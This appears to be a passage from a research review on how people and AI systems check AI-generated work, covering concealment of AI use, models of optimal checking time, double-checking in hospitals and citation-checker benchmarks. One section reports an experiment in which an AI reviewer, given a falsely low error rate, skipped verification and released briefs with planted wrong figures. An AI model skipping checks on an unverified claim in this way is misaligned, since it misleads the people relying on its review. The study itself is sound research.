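People who say they check may be telling the truth. One of Kelley's respondents wrote, "I always check if I'm not sure." Another, whose company required staff to check every AI response, used a second tool on the ones that seemed suspect. The Pinsent Masons associate who asked the AI program to confirm its own quotation could also have truthfully said in a survey that they had checked it.

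To tell a glance from a comparison with sources, an organisation needs other data. Suppose someone says they have checked a report with 30 references:

| Data | After a glance | After a comparison with the sources | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between opening and approving the report | A few minutes | Probably hours | The checker may have left the file open over lunch |
| Log of sources opened | None | All 30 | Opening a source isn't reading it |
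| The checker's notes | "Looks fine" | The page that supports each claim | A model can write such notes |
| Planted errors | Finds those that look odd | Should also find most fabricated references | The checker may look harder if they expect a test |

The logs can also help explain why a checker missed a planted error. A checker who passed a false claim without opening its source never compared the two. One who opened the source and still passed the claim either didn't read the relevant passage or misunderstood it.

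Kelley and Lee used surveys, and He and colleagues used records, so none of them could compare what a person said with what that person did. An office that surveyed its staff and also kept these logs could make the comparison. Employees who knew about the logs might open every link just to leave a trace, so it would be better to collect some of the data before performance ratings depended on it.

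## How pressure to appear knowledgeable affects checking

In surveys, people readily say that they skipped a check because they trusted the AI or were short of time, but they may be slower to say that they didn't want to look ignorant. Workers have an image concern when they worry about how an action will affect others' view of their competence, effort or judgement. Writers can reveal that they don't know whether a paragraph is right by asking a colleague or by writing "not sure about this" in the margin.

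Such concerns could let errors through in five steps. Suppose a client orders a report on pension law, and a junior consultant who has never worked on pensions has to write the chapter on employers' duties:

1. The client is paying for expertise, so the consultant doesn't want to admit that the subject is new.
2. A chatbot supplies ten fluent pages, which saves the consultant from having to ask anyone.
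3. The consultant edits the text until it sounds human and doesn't mention the chatbot.
4. The manager who reviews the report can't tell these ten pages from the ones the consultant wrote with real knowledge, so they get no extra attention.
5. The manager doesn't know pension law either, but signs off.

The explanation depends on all five steps, each of which sounds likely. If each step happened in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones had, all five would happen in only about a third of cases. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately.

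### Why experts avoid asking

Consultants were under pressure to appear knowledgeable long before they had chatbots. They have to learn about a client's business while giving the impression that they already understand it, which Bourgoin and Harvey (2018) call the learning-credibility tension in *Professional image under threat*. They studied consulting projects for almost two years and interviewed 79 consultants. In their summary, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, they explain that the obvious way to learn is to ask direct questions, but this might make the client think, "We shouldn't have to train you!"

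The consultants therefore learned indirectly. They collected facts from the client's documents and earlier projects, then presented them back to the client. They told stories about similar assignments, which encouraged the client to volunteer details. They also made PowerPoint figures partly to attract corrections, because a client who disliked a figure would criticise it without damaging the consultant's reputation.

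Showing a client a draft slide is quite a good way to check it, but only if the client knows the material better than the consultant does. If the slide leaves out a step in the client's approval process, for example, somebody in the room will probably say so. A chatbot makes it easy to fill slides with material that nobody in the room knows, such as the titles of law books, and then the consultant can't treat the client's silence as evidence that the slides are correct.

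The interviews are good evidence that experts feel pressure to hide gaps in their knowledge. Bourgoin and Harvey's summary gives no figures for errors in the consultants' reports, so it doesn't show whether the pressure made the work less accurate.

Other office workers face a similar problem when they need help. If they ask, they may get it, but they have to admit to a colleague or superior that they couldn't manage alone. Psychologists call this the help-seeker's dilemma, and *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on it. In an early study it cites, employees sought help sooner when they could do so more anonymously, as one would expect if embarrassment had been holding them back.

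### Asking a chatbot instead of a colleague

Asking a chatbot a question is usually private, so it causes little embarrassment. Chow and colleagues tested whether people who have used AI for a task are then less willing to ask a colleague about it. They gave each of 248 American office workers ten short scenarios about preparing a presentation due the same day. In most of the scenarios, but not all, the worker had used AI. Participants rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback.

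AI use lowered the average rating by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Proofing, which here meant getting feedback on the work itself, was the task closest to checking, and the drop there was 0.26 points. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points. When people were searching for information or wanted reassurance about their own view, the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

A quarter of a point is a modest change, and people may not behave at work as they expect to in an imagined scenario. Chow and colleagues also selected only participants who used AI often and did not distrust it.

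Embarrassment may have had little to do with the result. Participants who explained their answers often said that they needed the colleague less. If fear of looking foolish were the main obstacle, one would expect the least willingness to ask for help among socially anxious participants and those whose own teams made it harder to admit mistakes, but neither group was significantly less willing.

The evidence about junior staff is no clearer. In the scenarios with AI, they were about half a point less willing than managers to seek a colleague's help. But only 21 participants were managers, senior staff without a management role scored almost as low as the juniors, and length of service made no significant difference. Chow and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects the tasks people do in each role. The gap is weak evidence that juniors are afraid to ask for help, and it doesn't show whether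 they are afraid to challenge a senior colleague's mistake.

Some people check AI answers with colleagues despite the pressure to appear knowledgeable. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 professionals who used generative AI at work at least once a week. An accountant said she still had to confirm the AI's answers with senior staff or colleagues. An HR officer at an agricultural institution, who used chatbots to learn farming terms for investor reports, usually double-checked the results with her supervisor, although he was not keen on AI.

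### Why people hide their AI use

Several of Xia's interviewees saw removing the signs of AI from a text as proof of expertise. A university lecturer kept words that suggest a student has used AI, such as "delves" and "underscores", out of his own AI-assisted writing. "If you're very clever, no one actually knows you've used it," he said. A social media manager used a chatbot to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't tell her. She thought he was a genius, and he was pleased that colleagues would now come to him with such problems.

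Xia and colleagues distinguish concealment (hiding AI use to avoid other people's judgement) from critique (reworking the output because it isn't good enough). A marketing coordinator who reworks ChatGPT's draft using what she knows about her company may remove errors along with the signs of AI. If the lecturer only replaces "delves" with "examines", he removes a sign of AI without correcting any errors.

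A trainee solicitor gave the clearest example of concealment. She used a legal AI tool to answer questions about earlier cases, but said that older colleagues looked down on generative AI and would ask why she didn't use books, so it was "best not to agitate them". If those colleagues also review her work, they have the greatest need to know that she used AI.

Nineteen interviews can show that people have these motives, but not how common they are. Xia and colleagues do cite a survey in which 53% of employees had not told their employer about their AI use. Organisations may have similar motives for staying silent about AI, but it isn't public why Deloitte didn't tell its client that AI had caused the errors in its report.

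People who expect a penalty for using AI seem to be right. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll that found workplace penalties for AI users, and a study in which physicians read about colleagues who relied on generative AI and judged their clinical skills to be weaker. Chow and colleagues review other research in which people perceived AI users as lazier, less competent or less trustworthy. They also describe a study by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good.

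*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 41 freelancers. Sixteen (39%) told clients about their AI use only if asked, and five (12%) told them upfront. Most of those who kept quiet did so because AI use was so common that mentioning it felt unnecessary or awkward, not because they feared the client's reaction.

Many freelancers also assumed that the client already knew they had used AI, and 63.5% believed that clients could usually recognise it from the work alone. Clients were much less sure, and rated their own ability at 3.11 on a five-point scale, barely above the midpoint. About a quarter of clients (25.9%) expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. A freelancer can therefore give a client a false impression without meaning to.

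Fear seems to matter more when a client forbids AI. Hwang and colleagues showed 100 other freelancers real client policies and asked how they would respond. The freelancers were much more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. Under a ban, they often saw a reason to stay silent, because disclosure would only confirm that they had broken the rules. Clients who ban AI may therefore be the least likely to be told when it is used.

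### What the reviewer can't see

Suppose the pension report has 30 pages, and the manager has time to compare ten of them with their sources. The chatbot wrote ten of the pages, and those ten contain all six of the report's errors. A manager who knows which pages these are can check them all and, with enough care, find all six errors. A manager who picks ten pages at random will, on average, check about a third of the chatbot's pages and find two errors.

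This advantage shrinks if the consultant's own pages contain errors too. It could reverse if the manager checks only the AI-written pages and those are more accurate. The example shows how hiding AI use could lower the catch rate, but the interviews and surveys described here didn't measure how many errors reviewers found when they knew about the AI use and when they didn't.

Even freelancers who disclosed AI use often didn't tell the client enough to help them check the work. Those who waited for the client to ask typically said something like "I used it as a helper", which doesn't show which passages involved AI. Another nine of the 41 disclosed AI use but emphasised that they made the final decisions and checked accuracy themselves. They may well have done those checks, but the assurance gives the client a reason to do fewer.

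Some reviewers think they can recognise AI writing without any disclosure. A bid writer told Xia and colleagues that she found her coworkers' AI use "really obvious". But she only knows about the cases she noticed, and she might never notice AI use by a coworker who edits as carefully as the lecturer. A marketing manager compared the text with what he knew of the person's ability, and admitted this was not easy.

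The last step, in which someone signs off on material they can't judge, has the least direct evidence. The EduPanel experts who accepted the error in the biology video, and the people in Lee's survey who had trouble judging the AI's answers, show that checkers can lack the knowledge they need. But neither study shows that people approve such material because they are embarrassed to admit they don't understand it.

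The Pinsent Masons case is also an imperfect example, because both supervisors could have checked the invented rule by looking up the real one. Perhaps the senior associate didn't ask where the rule came from because asking would have felt like admitting ignorance, but she gave a different explanation.

### An experiment on visible AI use

Almog studied paid workers' concern about how others see them. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept the data of 449. Each received $10 to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as cat, oven and truck. After choosing a category, workers saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 85% of the time, and they could switch if it differed from their choice. The system classified images and did not generate text.

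The freelancers knew that an HR specialist would score them and that the company would invite 30% back at double the pay. Almog randomly assigned them to three groups:

- 150 workers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy.
- 150 learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.
- 149 learned the same, and that the company had assured the specialist of the candidates' good track record.

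Everyone also learned that the specialist had to predict who would be most accurate at the same task, again with AI help. The stated criterion therefore gave nobody a reason to avoid good advice.

The reassurance made no measurable difference, so Almog combined the two groups whose AI use was visible. (Workers often said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they then tried to meet by using less AI.)

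| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Time on first choice | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds |
| Time on the AI's recommendation | 10.1 seconds | 9.4 seconds |

The differences in switching and final accuracy were statistically significant at the 1% level. The small difference in accuracy before workers saw the AI's answer was not significant, nor was the difference in time spent on the recommendation. Visibility led workers to reject about four more recommendations per 100 images, and they gave nearly three fewer correct answers as a result.

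The visible group became more sceptical of the AI but not more careful, and their extra rejections were no better than random ones. Almog simulated what would have happened if the private group had rejected a random 14% of the recommendations they accepted. Their gain from using the AI would have fallen from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the visible group's 20.3.

To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a trait for the company to praise in public feedback on their profiles. He had told the visible group that this feedback would also report whether they used more AI than average. In that group, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgement over effort or skill, compared with 11.9% in the private group. This suggests that the visible group worried about seeming unsure of themselves. But Almog had also reminded them that heavy reliance on AI might concern future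 employers, which may have prompted some of the worry he was measuring.

The workers also penalised one another for relying on AI. Almog had 93 of them rate other workers' profiles, and paid them more if the worker they were paired with did well in the second job. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while an extra point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more accepted recommendations therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Some of this penalty could be sensible, because if two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched to the AI's answer less often probably got more images right unaided.

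### Why this cuts against the simple story

According to the five steps, people who fear looking ignorant turn to AI, but in Almog's experiment, people who feared looking unsure relied on it less and did worse as a result.

The two are easier to reconcile if people avoid whatever others can see and would judge badly. The pension consultant avoids asking the manager a question because the manager would notice, but can use the chatbot freely in private and hide it afterwards. Almog's visible group couldn't hide their switches, so they could look independent only by accepting less advice. If so, concern about how they look can lead people to use AI more or less, depending on what others can see, though no single experiment described here tested both effects.

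The audience probably matters too. Chow's participants were about 0.3 points more willing to seek a colleague's help when the colleague could see their exchange with the AI. Some said this would save them from describing the problem from scratch, or would prove that they had already tried. The colleague in Chow's scenarios was a peer, whereas the specialist in Almog's study influenced who got the next contract. Chow's scenarios also fixed how much the person had used AI, so participants couldn't respond by using it less.

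Rejecting advice reduced workers' accuracy in Almog's task because the AI was much more accurate than they were on their own. With a chatbot that invents references, the same reluctance to rely on AI could prevent errors. A lawyer who worries that the court will learn how much of a brief came from AI might look up the cases in a legal database. Almog's workers could only keep their own answer or take the AI's, so his experiment measured reliance on advice rather than verification in the sense used here.

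### When the same pressure leads people to check

Professionals also fear being publicly wrong, which can make them careful. The consultants in Bourgoin and Harvey's study prepared thoroughly because a mistake could expose their ignorance. The marketing coordinator in Xia's study didn't feel confident enough to pass ChatGPT's text on without looking at it herself. Accountability helped the students in the flight simulation in a similar way.

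Worrying about looking incompetent may encourage or discourage checking, depending on how likely others are to notice a mistake. Suppose a consultant would find a public error 50 times as embarrassing as asking a colleague to check a passage, and the colleague would catch any error. Asking is then less embarrassing on average only if the chance that the passage is wrong and someone notices is above one in 50. This favours checking in litigation, where others are more likely to notice mistakes, and staying quiet about a consulting report that few specialists will read.

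A more basic objection is that people can do much of the checking in private. A consultant can search a library catalogue for a book without the client or manager knowing, so the pressure to appear knowledgeable can't easily explain why people skip such checks. It better explains why they miss errors that only someone with more knowledge would notice, such as a wrong inference or a missing study, because catching those usually means asking someone.

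Time pressure and poor tools can explain many of the same failures without any concern about image. Freelancers told Hwang and colleagues that they needed AI to avoid falling behind, and one who was asked to complete 500 spreadsheet tasks in a few days took that as permission to use it. Overload also seems to explain much of the drop in human review at the software company. Fear of looking ignorant was not among the common obstacles that Lee's participants named. They might not have admitted to such a fear, but the survey gives no evidence for it.

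### Which steps have evidence

| Step | What researchers have found | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Asking is costly | Consultants said in interviews that questions could damage their credibility | That this makes their work less accurate |
| People turn to AI instead | People who imagine using AI are slightly less willing to ask colleagues | That they ask less at work, and that embarrassment is the reason |
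| People hide AI use | Workers describe doing so, and experiments find penalties for AI users | How much of the silence comes from fear and how much from habit |
| Reviewers can't tell what needs checking | Clients have little confidence that they can spot AI use | That reviewers find fewer errors as a result |
| Someone signs off on what they can't judge | Experts sometimes accept errors outside their knowledge | That they sign to avoid admitting it |

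None of the studies in this section measures how image concern changes the share of errors that a checker finds. Almog comes closest, because he randomly varied image concern and measured accuracy. But his workers chose between two answers about a picture, and their accuracy depended mostly on how often they followed an accurate system.

A test with planted errors could directly measure how pressure to appear knowledgeable affects checking. A firm could ask 126 junior staff to check the same AI-assisted report on a subject they only partly know. Researchers would plant 20 errors in it, some that a catalogue search would expose and others that take knowledge of the subject to spot. Everyone would get three hours, the same databases and a specialist who answers questions by message. The researchers would tell half the staff that the partner who hands out assignments will see how many questions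 they ask and which passages they mark as uncertain, and tell the other half that the partner will see neither.

The researchers could also tell half the people in each group that the partner will see how many of the planted errors they found. This would separate the fear of looking ignorant from the fear of missing something. The researchers would need to count false alarms as well as errors caught, since anyone can catch every error by marking every sentence. Logs of questions asked and sources opened would help explain any difference.

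If people whose questions were visible to others asked fewer questions and found fewer errors, with the same time and tools, worry about how they looked would have lowered the catch rate. If they asked fewer questions but opened more sources and found just as many errors, they would have made up for the unasked questions by checking privately. If individual catch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 63 people in each group would give about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Testing whether one fear changes the effect of the other would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

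To test the effect of hiding AI use, the researchers could give a similar report to other reviewers and mark the AI-written passages for only half of the reviewers.

An experiment would have to create real pressure without harming anyone's career. Almog's ethics committee worried that publishing workers' AI use on their profiles could hurt them, and he left AI use out of everyone's feedback after about 30% of those he asked objected. A well-paid extra assignment, like the second job in Almog's study, would give people a reason to care what the partner thinks.

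## Models of how much to check and how many checks to use

Anyone who checks a draft has to decide when to stop, since another hour might turn up another error or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats this as a search problem and works out how long the search should last. Lijo is an independent researcher who also works on AI software. Much of his mathematics comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s.

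### When another minute of checking pays

In Lijo's model, a draft contains either one error that matters or none. If there is an error, the checker has the same chance of finding it in each minute of checking until it is found. An error the checker finds takes some time to repair, while a missed one takes up much more time later, often someone else's.

The model needs four quantities:

- *q* is the draft error rate, the share of drafts that contain an error.
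- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair the error.
- *c* is the number of minutes the error costs if it gets out.

Suppose the checker plans to spend *V* minutes. The probability that the draft contains an error and that the check misses it is *q*e^(−*V*/κ). One more minute would find such an error with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. So the extra minute saves, on average,

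*q*e^(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*)/κ minutes.

This value shrinks as *V* grows, because a longer check leaves fewer errors to find. The checker should stop when the value falls to one minute. If *q* is below κ/(*c* − *R*), even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute, so the checker should skip the check. Above this threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(*q*/threshold).

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets out loses 600 minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if the chance of an error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking saves nearly 12 minutes on average, and the checker should continue for about 12 minutes, which catches roughly 92% of the errors.

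If the error rate is still 10% but the worker believes it is 1%, then by the same formula the worker checks for about 50 seconds and catches only 15% of the errors, so about 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. The worker seems to save 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors later take up about 46 minutes per draft, a net loss of nearly 34 minutes. The opposite mistake wastes less time. A worker who thinks every draft contains an error spends over 11 minutes too long on each, but catches some real errors in that time, so the net loss is only seven minutes.

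### Why a better AI may not make the released work more accurate

At the best stopping point, the share of drafts with a missed error is exactly the threshold, whatever the AI's error rate. If the rate in the example falls from 10% to 2%, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to four, and the catch rate falls from 92% to 58%. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The better AI has saved eight minutes of checking, and readers get work of the same quality as before. (A falling catch rate is therefore not proof of carelessness, since a sensible checker in this model would produce one too.)

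Only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85% does the worker stop checking, and from then on any further improvement reaches the reader.

Making errors easier to find would help sooner. If links to the exact passages cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to one, the threshold would fall to 0.17%. With a 10% draft error rate, the best check would take four minutes instead of 12, and a fifth as many errors would remain after it. Lijo predicts this effect but hasn't tested it.

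An office can safely stop checking only if it knows that the error rate is below the threshold. If the rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance that *k* drafts in a row contained no error would be 0.9915^*k*, which falls below 5% at 352 drafts. The office would therefore need to audit about 352 drafts of the same kind of work in a row, and find no errors, before it could claim with 95% confidence that checking is no longer worthwhile.

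Even an AI that should pass this test can easily fail it. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would produce 352 drafts without an error only about one time in six. The figure of 352 also assumes that the audits find every error. If they catch only 80%, the office needs about 440 drafts with no errors found.

### Where the results break down

Steady search is the most doubtful assumption. Someone who compares 30 references with a catalogue won't find any more nonexistent titles by searching after they reach the end of the list. A checker who doesn't know the subject may not notice a wrong inference however long they look.

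Lijo also tried detection curves in which the error becomes easier or harder to find as the search goes on. The best checking time no longer followed the logarithm, and the share of errors that went undetected changed as the AI improved. The effect of overtrust remained. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the overtrusting worker was faster and less accurate, and in the other was neither slower nor more accurate. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a worker who believes the error rate is lower never has reason to check longer.

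The model also assumes that the worker commits to a checking time in advance. If the worker instead stops checking after finding the first error, the released error rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts contain an error and 0.84% when 2% do, so slightly more errors get through when the AI is better. Real drafts can contain several errors, so stopping at the first would be worse than these figures suggest.

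The model also simplifies by assuming that repairs always work and that checkers raise no false alarms. It assumes the worker knows the error rate and the costs, and cares about the costs that fall on others. Few offices have measured any of these, so the 12 minutes in the example is an illustration and shouldn't be used as a checking rule.

### What happened when an AI did the checking

Lijo tested some of the predictions on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed briefs containing nine financial figures from three companies. Another Claude model had drafted the briefs, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its prompt set the time for each lookup at three minutes and the loss from a released error at ten hours, so checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and was worth it if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an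 error.

When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was more abrupt than the formula implies. In 96% of the reviews, it looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or higher it checked everything in all of them. A full check caught every planted error, so the experiment couldn't test whether the released error rate stays constant.

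Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error when 30% did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and released nine of the 40 briefs with a wrong figure. When it was given the true rate, it released none with a wrong figure. Under the time values set in the prompt, overtrust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from released errors. The reviewer still corrected every wrong figure that it looked up, so it hadn't become worse at recognising errors. A warning to treat the stated track record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

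This experiment tested an AI reviewer rather than people, and used only one model on one kind of task. The reviewer had exact prices in its prompt and often wrote out the sums before deciding, whereas a manager with a report to sign has no such prices and may be tired or embarrassed. Lijo fixed his hypotheses before the main run but didn't file them with an outside registry, and Claude, which he was testing, helped him write the code and the paper.

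Lijo had to check all 140 briefs to learn that the drafting model had made no errors of its own in them. Given that result, checking the model's work was a waste of time at these prices.

### When the worker and the employer want different amounts of checking

The person who checks often doesn't bear the loss from errors. Suppose the firm loses 600 minutes when an error is released, but the employee who missed it loses only 60. The employee's threshold for checking is then an error rate of 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At a 10% error rate, the employee gains nothing by checking, while the firm would want 12 minutes of checking.

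*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds its model around this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. The worker weighs success against effort, while the employer cares more about success and less about the worker's effort. Lijo's model leaves out doing the task by hand, because its worker always starts from an AI draft.

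Small changes can make Huang's worker switch abruptly between options. Suppose a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and can't spot the AI's errors. If the AI gets 65% right, the worker may keep working by hand because the effort saved isn't worth losing ten percentage points of accuracy. If a new version gets 70% right, the loss is only five points, and the same worker may hand over everything. The employer then gets 70% of tasks done correctly instead of 75%, even though the AI has improved.

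Better checking skills can have the same effect if they make delegation attractive before the worker can catch enough errors to justify it. Overestimating the AI makes such losses more common, but they also occur when the worker knows exactly how good it is. Workers who are good at checking produce better work with the AI.

Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on a clinician who read 38 cases, which they say doesn't validate the model. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, which got 14 right on its own. They infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the estimate depends on the one-case difference between the clinician's score with the AI and the AI's score alone, so it could easily have been zero.

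### How review time limits the time saved

Even if an AI produced a perfect draft instantly, someone would still have to read and check it. If a report takes ten hours to write by hand and two hours to check, AI can't make the whole job more than five times faster unless the check also gets faster.

*GDPval* (2025), which compares AI output with experts' work on professional tasks, includes a scenario in which an expert reviews each AI draft, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task by hand if no draft is good enough. According to Lijo's reading of its figures, the tasks took experts 404 minutes by hand. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and review took 109. Even if every draft were acceptable, the work would be only about 3.6 times faster. When experts try one draft and redo the whole task if it fails, the estimate is 1.12 times. OpenAI had announced that models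 could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that counts only the model's time. (The 109 minutes is how long graders took, and a reviewer at work might take more or less.)

The software company that doubled its output avoided this limit by reviewing less. He et al. found that the added pull requests were also larger, so keeping the old level of scrutiny would have required review time to grow faster than the number of pull requests.

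Skipping checks saves time overall only if correcting the extra errors takes less time than the checks would have. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment described earlier, consultants who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to it finished the difficult task 11.5 minutes sooner on average, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Lijo divides the first number by the second and gets 47 minutes. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation would take less than 47 minutes to correct. Most wrong investment recommendations would presumably take longer.

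### Adding a second check

An office that wants fewer errors can also add a second checker. Suppose a report contains 100 errors and two checkers would each catch 60% of them. The first leaves 40. If the second checker is independent of the first, the second catches 60% of those, leaving 16. But if the second checker catches only 20% of what the first missed, 32 remain.

To find out what a second check adds, an office has to count how many of the first checker's misses it catches. The second checker's catch rate when tested alone can be the same whether they catch many of those misses or few. For example, if the first checker catches 60 of 100 errors, a second who catches 52 of those 60 and eight of the other 40 also has a catch rate of 60%.

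If 10% of drafts contain an error and the first check catches 60% of them, 4% of drafts still have one. Using Lijo's figures, an independent second check with the same catch rate would save about 14 minutes per draft, before subtracting the time the check takes. A second check that catches only 20% of the remaining errors would save less than five. If the second check takes ten minutes, it saves time overall only in the first case. A third independent check would save less than six minutes, because so few errors are left.

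### Why two checkers miss the same errors

Two checkers can miss the same errors even if they work separately. If 60 of 100 errors are fabricated references and 40 are unsupported claims, two people who only search for titles might each catch all 60 and miss all 40. The second search would then add nothing, but someone who reads the cited passages could catch many of the unsupported claims. If an analyst and a manager both compare a report with the same faulty spreadsheet, neither will find the fault.

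Shared assumptions have the same effect. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, quotes a nurse who saw no need to recheck an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". If both nurses reason this way, neither will catch a dose that was already wrong on Wednesday.

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines, so they provide some of the best evidence on double-checking. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports on observers who watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses made an independent one for only 36 (1%). For 92.5% of the 3,563, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such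 as what the dose should be. The researchers call this a primed check.

The required double-checks had no significant association with fewer errors, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well those work. When nurses double-checked without being required to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have paid more attention because they had a reason to check, or the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful anyway. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, so a second signature takes up substantial staff time even when it adds little.

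*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison with a more favourable result: 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. If the cases were otherwise similar, the second checker removed about 29% of the errors that would have remained, which is much closer to the 20% in the example than to the 60%.

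Laboratory experiments can separate reliance on a colleague from other causes. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter E. People working alone found 40% of the targets, so two of them working independently should find about 65%. Cymek also tested people who falsely believed they had a partner whose results they couldn't see. When their results were combined in pairs afterwards, the pairs found 71%. Because the pairs were formed only afterwards, neither member could have influenced what the other found.

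In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first. They spent less time on each image than the first inspectors did, but the pairs still found about 67% of the targets in the final part of the task. A second check can therefore still be useful when the inspector sees a colleague's work.

The colleague's reliability may explain some of the difference. Cymek also describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. An office that has its best checker go first may therefore get less benefit from the second check.

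People can also rely on a machine while appearing to check its work. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the ones it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the task and then missed five. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked over almost the entire surface of the boards and took their time. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot paid less attention to what they saw, though they couldn't measure attention directly.

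Individual feedback seems to help. In an earlier experiment by Cymek, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the monitoring of an automated system individually found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well individually as people working alone, and having a second person helped again.

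## Tests of software as a second checker

A program can also do the second check. Confirming that a reference exists mostly requires looking it up, but judging whether a source supports a claim, or whether an argument holds, requires reading it. Software is much better at confirming references than at making these judgments.

### How a citation checker works

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, describe how their checker, CiteTracer, handles a reference:

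1. It finds the bibliography in the PDF and splits each reference into title, authors, journal or conference, year, identifier and so on. A language model compares the result with an image of the page, since a misread letter in a surname would later look like an author's mistake.
2. It looks for the work among references it has already confirmed, then follows any link in the reference, then queries eight scholarly sources, and finally searches the web. It stops once it has confirmed the reference.
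3. It compares each field with the records it found, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and known abbreviations.
4. Language models judge whatever these rules leave open. The verdict is "real", "hallucinated" or "potential". The last covers cases such as an author's nickname or a blog post that no catalogue lists.

For the marketing paper cited with the wrong authors, the checker could therefore show the writer which field to correct.

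A checker needs a verdict for doubtful cases because no database lists every publication. If three databases each list 90% of real papers and their gaps are unrelated, a checker that flags any reference missing from at least one of them will wrongly flag 27% of real papers. Flagging only references missing from all three would reduce that to 0.1%.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on a large set of real and false references. GPT-5.1 with access to three databases caught 97% of the false references but also flagged 48% of the real ones, because it tended to apply the stricter rule and flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. It flagged 41% of the real ones when it judged from memory, without any database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43% of the real references when given a lookup tool, more than three times as many as without it.

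Recent papers are harder to check because databases take time to add them, and a model that judges from memory may never have seen them. Without databases, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of papers from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which have later training data, wrongly flagged 12% and 7%.

### Catch rates and false alarms

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared their own checker with general models and with GPTZero's commercial tool. Their checker uses one model to read references, searches the web and scholarly sites, and uses Gemini 3 Flash to compare the fields. They used two test sets. For the first, they took real references and altered some, for example by swapping a technical term in the title or inventing an author. The second contains 2,889 real and 467 false references from actual manuscripts, which they checked by hand.

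| Checker | False references caught, generated set | Real references flagged, generated set | False references caught, actual manuscripts | Real references flagged, actual manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' own | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
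| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

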